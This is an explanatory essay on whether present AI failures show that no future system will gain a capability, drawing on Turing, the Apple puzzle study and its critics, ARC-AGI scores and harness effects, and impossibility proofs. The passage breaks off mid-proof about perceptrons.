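# Does the failure of today's AI to show a capability mean that future systems will never have it?

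## The inference and the different claims it runs together

People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will ever match human beings often point to a task that today's systems cannot do and conclude that no AI system will ever do it. This argument is about as old as the electronic computer, and the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already collected examples of it. It matters in practice because a government that accepts it has little reason to prepare for machines with the missing capability. A capability here means a task or range of tasks that a system can do reliably under stated conditions.

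In a well-known case, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of language models, gave short everyday problems to GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of them, a test of numerical reasoning, began with two trophies on a table. GPT-2 did badly, and Marcus took the result to show that a system cannot learn to speak correctly just by being fed enough text. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disagrees with Marcus, summarizes his conclusion in *My Bet* as "something more is necessary".

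To get from GPT-2's mistakes to "no AI will ever do this", one needs three steps:

1. Present AI systems lack the capability.
2. Systems of the same design will always lack it, however large or well trained.
3. No other design would supply it.

If all three hold, no AI system will ever have the capability. The conclusion follows even without the observation about present systems, because it is enough that GPT-2's design can never do the task and no other design can either. The test of GPT-2 matters only as evidence about that design, and it has almost no bearing on designs that nobody has tried.

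Marcus did not claim that every other design would fail as well. He thought something more was necessary, which leaves open that a design with that addition might succeed. Alexander objected to the claim about GPT-2's own design. He put Marcus's questions, word for word, to an advanced version of GPT-3, and added a similar example each time in case OpenAI had patched in the published ones. He reports in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists soon disappeared. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus grants that the models had got better but still sees no reason to think that the underlying problem has gone away. The two men largely agree about the test results but disagree about what the models that failed were lacking.

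### Large language models, scaling and chain of thought

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are large language models (LLMs), and most current arguments about what AI cannot do concern LLMs. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. To train it, developers run it on an enormous amount of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the parameters slightly to make those words more probable. They don't write in the rules of arithmetic, so whatever the network can do with trophies on a table comes from these adjustments and from post-training, a later stage in which developers train it further on instructions, people's ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

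Scaling means improving such a system by using more parameters, more training text and more computation, while keeping the method the same.

Chain of thought instead gives the same network far more computation to spend on a problem. An LLM does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so a model that must answer at once has little chance to work through the problem. If it first writes intermediate steps, each step becomes part of the input for the next, much as a person uses scratch paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes how developers trained larger models over the preceding year and also made significant gains by letting systems compute more intermediate steps before a final answer.

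### Four meanings of "cannot"

An approach, or paradigm, is a family of systems that share a basic design and training method. With that word in hand, "AI cannot do X" may mean any of the following:

- This model cannot do X.
- This approach cannot do X at any size.
- This approach cannot do X even with added parts, such as a calculator, a memory or a camera.
- No machine can do X.

Each claim covers more systems than the one above it. Let *m* be the tested model, *F* its family at every size, *F⁺* that family together with all versions that have added parts, and *M* all possible machines. Then *m* belongs to *F*, *F* lies inside *F⁺*, and *F⁺* lies inside *M*. If nothing in *M* can do X, then nothing in *F* can, including *m*. But a failure of *m* is compatible with success almost anywhere else in *F* or *M*.

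Public statements about AI often make one of these claims and get quoted as another. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is a good example because his language is so strong. On the Big Technology Podcast he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", which is a claim about an approach at any size. His argument compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In the version of the calculation Gamble records in *AI for the Real World*, the optic nerve carries about one byte per second along each of roughly a million fibres per eye, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes for both eyes. The text used to train a modern LLM is of the same order of magnitude, and a person would need some 400,000 years to read it. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reproduces the conclusion he draws,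 that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic shows that sight is a rich source of data, but children born blind are a reason to doubt that intelligence requires it. Even if LeCun is right, his conclusion applies to systems that learn from text alone, not to those that also learn from video. He can hardly mean that no machine could succeed, since his own research aims to build machines that learn to predict the world, partly by watching it.

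Even a claim confined to LLMs can mean several things. A reader commenting on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, separated three versions of "LLMs will never reach AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks). The first is that scaling up the present setup will not be enough. The second is that the obstacle is the training objective of predicting text, and that a transformer, the standard network design for LLMs, could succeed with other data or another objective. The third is that the obstacle is the transformer itself, and that a language model with a different architecture could succeed.

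A second reader replied that they more or less believed all three, and added that text is "definitely rich enough" as a source. LeCun reaches a similar conclusion about LLMs for nearly the opposite reason. Adding video might remove the obstacle if LeCun is right, but if the second reader is right, it would not, and the design would have to change.

Where an approach ends is also partly a matter of choice. In the same discussion, Byrnes remarked that LLMs had largely succeeded by giving up on reinforcement learning, except as an optional step at the end of training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for what it does. By February 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers were getting more and more of their improvements from post-training. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of that stage. Someone who said in 2023 that LLMs would never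 do X, and repeats it today, may be talking about two rather different families. The proponent of the claim about an approach has to state which changes would still count as the same approach before anyone can test it.

### "Not this way", "not soon" and "never"

Byrnes wrote his essay because he thought people kept confusing claims of this kind. He defines an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects LLMs, and usually their closer relatives, to level off before they become "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. Some expect this for the theoretical reason that LLMs are not the right sort of thing, and others for the empirical reason that data or computing power will run out first. Byrnes counts himself a plateau-ist, but he thinks it obvious that transformative AI will come eventually. He cites the human brain as proof that such AI is possible, and he expects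 people to be able to run the brain's algorithms on computer chips one day.

Byrnes gives two examples of the confusion. The writer Venkatesh Rao argued that a language model trained on internet text would not become a powerful agent, whereas an AI trained with a robot body might, and treated this as enough to dismiss worries about AI. Byrnes answers that if AI needs a body to become a powerful agent, people will sooner or later build AI with bodies. Sarah Constantin, in an essay headed "Why I am not an AI doomer", accepts that AGI is possible in principle and dangerous by default. She disputes only that it will arrive soon and by way of scaling LLMs. Byrnes reasonably thinks she should have picked a different title, because a reader who saw only the heading would think she rejects the possibility.

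Constantin's two doubts are also separable. One can believe that LLMs are a dead end and still expect another approach to succeed within ten or twenty years, which Byrnes regards as long enough for one to mature. Or one can believe that LLMs will eventually succeed, but very slowly. "Never" implies "not soon", but not the reverse. The two claims are also tested differently. A forecast that AI will not do X before 2035 will be settled by then. A single success would refute "never", but no amount of waiting can establish it.

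Present failures are much better evidence that AI will not have a capability soon than that it never will. Next year's systems will probably resemble this year's, so this year's failures are some evidence of what next year's will be unable to do. The resemblance weakens with each further year, and so does the evidence.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction to his essay, saying that he stands by the argument but regrets the word "plateau". He points out that chess engines show no sign of levelling off: the 2026 version of the program Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the one before. But they would still be stuck at 50 per cent on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. Steady progress in some areas therefore does not rule out a permanent limit in another.

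### Turing's diagnosis

In a section of his paper headed "Arguments from Various Disabilities", Turing offered an explanation of why people generalise so easily from the machines they have seen to all machines. People who make these arguments grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but insist that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream.

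Turing observes that people usually offer no support for these statements, and he suspects that they rest on scientific induction, the practice of generalising from observed cases. A man has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly, limited to one narrow purpose and showing little variety in their behaviour, and he concludes that machines in general must have these properties. Turing compares him with most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The children's observations are correct but come from only one part of the world.

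He also attributes many of the limitations to the very small storage of most machines. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was rare. He argues that complaining that a machine cannot behave in many different ways is just complaining that it cannot store much. If so, people had mistaken a limit of machines with little storage for a limit of all machines. Alexander attributes the same mistake to Marcus.

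Turing makes a related point about Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never finished, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree, who took her remark to be about the machines "constructed or projected at the time" and left open whether later equipment might think for itself. Turing agrees and adds that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that could think for itself. Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine had such a power, but that did not show that it lacked it.

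Turing's diagnosis is weak as a refutation, because it only explains where he believes the "never" claims come from, and a claim with a poor origin can still be true. He admits later in the paper that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. Some claims about all machines also seem safe. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) recalls confident pronouncements that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at the board game Go, both of which machines have since done. He still holds that no machine will break the laws of physics, or compute a function that lies beyond every Turing machine, the idealised computer that defines what step-by-step calculation can achieve. These two exceptions are based on physical and mathematical theory rather than on the failures of existing computers.

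### How far a failure shifts the odds

Induction from present machines, then, does not deliver the conclusion with certainty. It may still make the conclusion more probable, and the rule for updating a probability on new evidence shows by how much. Let *L* be the hypothesis that an approach can never do a task at any size, and let *E* be the observation that a present model of that kind fails at it:

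odds on *L* after the failure = odds on *L* before × P(*E* given *L*) / P(*E* given not-*L*)

If *L* is true, the model is bound to fail, so the top of the fraction is 1. The result then depends on the bottom, which is the probability that this model would fail even if a larger one would succeed. Suppose someone starts at even odds on *L*. For a small, early model such as GPT-2, that probability might be 0.9, and seeing the failure would move the person from 50 per cent to about 53. If the model were so large that it would have failed with a probability of only 0.2 without a limit, the same observation would move them to about 83 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show why two people can reasonably change their views by very different amounts after seeing the same failure. The calculation also concerns only one approach, and extending the conclusion to all machines requires a separate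 argument about the alternatives.

### The opposite inference

Optimists often reason in the other direction, arguing that AI systems have kept overcoming their failures and so will overcome the ones that remain. The law blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes the international report's findings that leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Alexander argued this way when he predicted that the flaws of the image generator DALL-E would soon disappear, citing how quickly GPT's had. Like the inference Turing criticised, this one extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones. It also assumes that the improvement will continue and that it will reach the task in question. According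 to heise online, general-purpose models that excelled in complex settings still failed in early 2026 at some simple tasks, such as counting objects. An optimist will expect scaling or post-training to fix counting next. A plateau-ist of Byrnes's kind can accept that, but will ask whether some of the remaining tasks are out of reach for LLMs, as sports trivia is for Stockfish.

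## What a failed test shows about an approach

A failed test counts against LLMs as an approach only if nothing more ordinary explains it. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls it a "classic blunder" to pass over the mundane explanations of a model's score in favour of the grand one. Most of the mundane explanations are of these kinds:

- The test may be faulty. A puzzle can have no solution, or the answer key can be wrong.
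- The prompt may ask for something harder than what the tester wants to know about.
- The harness may hold the model back. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls its tools, its memory and its number of attempts.
- The model may have too little computation for the problem. In *PotARCin* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 37.6 per cent of a set of abstract puzzles fully right when it could write out its reasoning first, and 21.8 per cent when it could not.
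- The model may have had too little training of the right sort, which developers can remedy without touching the design.

One well-known study ran into nearly all of them.

### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published a paper that many readers took as proof that LLMs cannot reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "large reasoning models", which are LLMs that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The Apple team distrusted ordinary mathematics tests, because the questions may have leaked into the training data. They used four puzzles instead, whose size they could raise one notch at a time:

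- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a boat with *k* seats. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
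- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and used a simulator to check every move. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of output. They also ran versions of the same models that answer without a long chain of thought.

On the smallest puzzles, the plain versions did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to roughly zero, which the paper calls "collapse". This began at seven or eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, at four pieces a side in Checker Jumping (24 moves), and at three pairs in River Crossing (only 11 moves).

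Two other results surprised Shojaee and colleagues more. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, it wrote less reasoning, although most of its budget was still unused. Models also collapsed at about the same point when the prompt included the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and they only had to carry it out. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

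In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus points out that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and he calls the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI "truly remote" if they cannot solve it too. He concedes that many ordinary people also go wrong with eight discs, but replies that people invented computers precisely to do such tedious work. That is reasonable to ask of a computer, but it is a different standard from matching people, and a model does not fall short of people by failing where they also fail.

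Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but could not solve the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are scarce on the web. If so, at least one of the four failures reflects a shortage of examples rather than a barrier.

### Impossible puzzles and output limits

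The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen says the model Claude Opus wrote most of this short comment, which points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. With three seats in the boat, nobody can get six or more pairs across. Apple had tested models on such puzzles and counted every model as failing them.

Lawsen's second objection was about the length of the answer. The models had to print every move, and he estimated ten tokens per move, so an answer for n discs needs about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens then allows 12 or 13 discs, which is a poor explanation for a collapse at eight, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier draft had assumed that models must reprint the whole list of moves at each step of their reasoning, which gave a limit of six or seven discs and fitted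 Apple's results. When commenters pointed out the mistake, Lawsen corrected the figures but kept the conclusion, now arguing that the models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they can use. He cites a replication in which a model stopped with a remark about avoiding too long an answer.

He also changed the prompt to ask for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Several of the leading models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory. His remark about Blocks World is stronger. Apple's prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, which is a far harder problem than finding a valid solution of any length, but the simulator accepted any valid solution.

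In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. But they rejected the argument that models failed because the solutions were too long to write out, and they had good evidence. In the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, before the model had run out of space.

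Errors accumulating at a constant rate don't explain Apple's data. Lawsen gives the arithmetic for such errors. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets *T* tokens right in a row with probability *p*ᵀ, so even 99.99 per cent accuracy gives a flawless run of 10,000 tokens less than 37 per cent of the time. But at a constant error rate, a model that usually slips around move 40 would get through the 31 moves of the five-disc puzzle only about half the time, and Claude's success there was nearly perfect. Claude also lasted more than 100 moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve, so something about the larger puzzles made each move harder for it.

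Apple's team also tested whether randomness caused the collapse, by setting DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most probable token every time. The model still collapsed, but in Blocks World it did so at 4 blocks, compared with 30 under the usual random sampling. The team reasonably treats this as evidence that sampling does not cause the collapse. It is also evidence that changing one setting can move the point of collapse a long way, which makes that point a poor measure of what the model's design allows.

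### What the reruns found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, which requires either a boat with at least four seats or at most 2*k* − 1 pairs for a boat with *k* seats. Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, but a fourth seat makes the puzzle easy at any size. It had most difficulty with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple had used in the three-pair puzzle that other reasoning models mostly failed. The design these models share with Gemini therefore cannot explain their failure.

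The result for the Tower of Hanoi was different. The Spanish team asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the resulting position, so that no answer could be too long. Gemini still failed more often as discs were added, and its performance collapsed at around eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four discs on. Most of their moves were legal, but they kept returning to earlier positions. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no model's answer to the Tower of Hanoi reached the 30,000-token limit, which also suggests that answer length doesn't explain the failures.

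So critics were right about River Crossing, and Apple was largely right that reasoning models of mid-2025 could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from LLMs that splits the Tower of Hanoi into small parts and completes more than a million moves, about what 20 discs require, without a mistake. The failure therefore applies to models that work through the puzzle in one long answer, but not to the same kind of model with some added machinery, the family *F⁺* of the previous section.

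Apple's researchers would object that this misses the point, because they excluded tools deliberately. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to do integrals with software in an exam meant to test understanding. Excluding tools is sensible for studying how a model reasons. But someone who asks whether AI will ever be able to do a task also wants to know what it can do with tools.

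### The ARC-AGI scores

A single study covers only some models at one time, but LLMs have been tracked for years with the ARC-AGI tests, whose makers designed them to test for abilities they believed LLMs lacked. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, recounts their history. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that take more steps to work out. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The games, all of which people can solve, come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the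 goal.

The contest results in the table below are from the foundation's paper. The launch score for ARC-AGI-3 is from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the July 2026 scores are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last score is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
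|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Leading contest entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
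| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The contest entries ran under strict limits on computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, so their scores understate what was possible at the time. The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 also exaggerates both the early failure and the later rise. The score for each level is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the AI needs, then squared, with a maximum of 1. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1 per cent for the level. If its successor takes only twice as many as the human, it gets 25 per cent, so a fivefold gain in efficiency raises the score 25-fold.

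Even so, AI systems are clearly improving on these tests, and the tests' makers have underestimated that progress too. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's contest, called the unclaimed grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Shortly after the contest closed, a preview of OpenAI's o3 did remarkably well on ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The foundation also expected that AI would continue to need more actions than people in ARC-AGI-3. But six months after that test's launch, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels.

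Passing a test can also have a mundane explanation, such as training on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate millions of tasks resembling the public ones, have a model solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, by accident or design. It points to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the tests' own numbering of colours in its reasoning although nothing in the prompt mentioned it. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, it improved on its predecessor Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in an unfamiliar way. Developers may have taught these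 models the kind of puzzle more than the general skill it was meant to measure.

That possibility weakens the inference from high scores to general intelligence. It does much less to support the claim that LLMs could never do such tasks, because if extra practice removes a failure, the failure came from a lack of training.

FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had a similar history. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best score when it launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for the new model. The two scores are for slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected the collection in between. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports that the update addressed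 errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If such an error is in the answer key, a correct solution is marked as a failure.

### How much depends on the harness

ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, the 62.7 per cent in the table and a score of 99.9 per cent, both on the same games.

In the foundation's Standard harness, every company's model works through the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses long conversations where a simpler harness would cut them off. Changing the harness has a larger effect than letting the model reason for longer. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best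 result in the Standard harness. The better runs also cost less. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, and the one that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,000.

OpenAI had found the same thing two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but the explanation is plausible, since a player who forgot their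 theory of the game after each move would do badly.

This casts doubt on at least one earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why the two models had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. It lists several common faults, including failing to turn the effect of an action into a general rule and failing to learn the game even after beating a level. These may partly be weaknesses of reasoning, but a model would make the same mistakes if the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 5 and Astra did far better than the older models even without the Provider Adapter.

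A harness can also give a model too much help. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built it a harness by hand, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Most of the first score belongs to the people who built the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that a harness is unfair if it was made for the test or contains knowledge of its format, while general settings that every customer can use are fair. By that rule, the Provider Adapter result counts as the model's own. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9 per cent belongs to "an assembled system" and that the proper comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7 against 7.8. That is correct for ranking models, but the higher figure matters when deciding whether an approach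 has reached its limit, because a limit has to hold under the best fair conditions.

ARC Prize does not regard either figure as proof of AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people deal with.

### Did the approach improve, or did it change?

Someone who said in 2023 that LLMs would never solve tasks like these can still claim to have been right. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two periods. From 2019 to 2024, developers scaled up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The resulting "base LLMs" did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and the foundation says that the latest ones were still doing badly in March 2026. It thinks base LLMs can only recall and blend patterns from their training data. Scores rose sharply with the reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the foundation's leaderboard lists "Base LLMs" and "Reasoning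 Systems" separately. *ARC-AGI-2* concludes that progress "requires moving beyond simply scaling" the older method.

An optimist will describe the same events as a success for LLMs. The reasoning models are still neural networks that produce text one token at a time, and developers made them from base LLMs. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Carlini explains how DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek gave its existing model, DeepSeek-V3, many hard problems. When the model answered correctly, the company trained it to do more of what it had just done, and when it answered wrongly, less.

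Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at answer time arrived together here, and the evidence does not separate their effects well. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved a fifth of the puzzles in *PotARCin* without its chain of thought, and Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort. Both models had already been through reinforcement learning, so these results do not show what text prediction alone can do, though they might suggest that written reasoning matters less than people think.

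Much of the disagreement disappears once each side states exactly what it is claiming. The claim that scaling up text prediction alone will not be enough has held up well so far, but the claim that no system built on an LLM will succeed has proved false for ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. The second claim is the one that matters to governments and employers, because they will have to deal with whatever developers build, whatever it is called.

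Carlini proposes naming in advance a specific thing that LLMs will never do, and admitting error if they do it. He was wrong himself around 2021, when he was confident that training on the next token could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. Other people thought LLMs could not solve problems that need more than a fixed number of reasoning steps, but chain of thought let them do so. As with any claim about an approach, whoever makes such a prediction also has to say what still counts as an LLM.

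### Three hypotheses after a run of failures

The previous section calculated how far a failure should shift the odds that one approach is limited. Adding the alternatives to that calculation shows how far failures support the claim that no AI system will ever do the task. The numbers here are invented. Suppose someone gives a probability of 50 per cent to this approach eventually doing the task, 45 per cent to only some other approach being able to, and 5 per cent to no machine being able to. The approach then fails repeatedly. Such a run of failures had a probability of 20 per cent if the approach will eventually succeed, and was certain if either of the other hypotheses is true.

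| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of the failures | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This approach will succeed | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Only another approach can | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 75% |
| No machine can | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 8% |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.60. The failures count heavily against the approach. They also raise "no machine can" from 5 to 8 per cent, but only because the first hypothesis has lost probability. "Only another approach can" is still nine times as probable as "no machine can", and more failures of the same approach won't change that ratio. Even if they ruled the approach out completely, the probabilities of the other two hypotheses would be 90 and 10 per cent.

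Only evidence about other approaches can change that ratio. For the Tower of Hanoi, such evidence has existed for decades, since an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. The probability that no machine can solve it is therefore zero, however badly LLMs do.

Mundane explanations for a failure raise the 0.2. If the harness discards the model's reasoning, even an approach with a bright future might fail with a probability of 0.9, and the three figures become about 47, 47 and 5 per cent, hardly different from where they started. If the puzzle has no solution, the probability is 1 and the figures don't change. It is also wrong to multiply by 0.2 again for each new failure when the failures have a common cause, because ten models that fail in the same harness may provide little more evidence than one.

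The success of reasoning models on ARC-AGI refutes the third hypothesis. It also confirms the first if those models are LLMs, or the second if they are a new approach. The arithmetic does not determine what counts as "this approach", so it cannot show which of the two is confirmed.

### Signs of a real limit

Repeated failures are stronger evidence of a limit when scores stay flat as models get larger and newer. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on tasks they had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought. On one puzzle, every model from GPT-3 to GPT-5.5 scored 0 or 1 per cent, while scores on another rose from 25 to 99 per cent over the same period. The lack of progress on the first puzzle, despite the improvement on the second, makes it quite likely that there is a limit on models' ability to answer the first one immediately.

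The same results also show that failure across several generations of models doesn't prove a permanent limit. On a third puzzle, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 all scored zero. Then Opus 4.5 scored 5 per cent, Opus 4.6 15 per cent and GPT-5.5 31 per cent, although Opus 4.7, a newer model than Opus 4.6, scored zero.

The failure should also persist when the model has a harness that provides memory, tools, plenty of computation and repeated attempts. The failure on ARC-AGI-3 did not persist. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, though the model scored 30.2 per cent on the official leaderboard. If models still fail with a harness of that kind, and it contains no human solution to the task, that rules out most of the mundane explanations.

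An explanation of why the approach must fail would help most. Carlini compares the situation to trying to reach the moon. Taller towers and then hot-air balloons get people closer, but physics explains why neither will ever get there. He sees no such law for LLMs, only a series of limits that people expected them not to pass. He still suspects that something fundamental will eventually get in the way, but admits he has no evidence for this.

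There is at least a candidate explanation for the failures on the Apple puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that three properties of a puzzle limit models that produce their answer piece by piece: how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are available, and how fast the solution grows with the size of the puzzle. It relates these properties through a model of compounding errors. That would explain why such a model eventually fails at the Tower of Hanoi as discs are added, since each disc doubles the length of the solution. But the erratic failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that length is not the only factor. *LEAD* (2026) has models write out the position after every move, which lets researchers distinguish a badly chosen move from a correct one that the model carried out wrongly. It treats the inability to recover from an error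 as the bottleneck.

Developers can also use such an explanation to work out what to change. Errors compound only if they go uncorrected, and the system that completed a million moves avoided the problem by keeping each part of the work short. Compounding errors are therefore good evidence that LLMs are limited when they must produce one long, uncorrected answer, but weak evidence that they are limited when they can divide a task and check their work.

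## Proofs that one kind of system cannot do a task

A mathematical proof is the best possible explanation of why an approach must fail. It covers every system that fits its definitions, including those nobody has built, but no others. Its value as evidence about AI depends on how closely those definitions match the systems people use. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of such results and found some too specific, or too reliant on unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

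### One layer and two layers

The most famous example comes from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that makes its decision with a single threshold unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise.

Such a unit cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ did the job. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes a condition:

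- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

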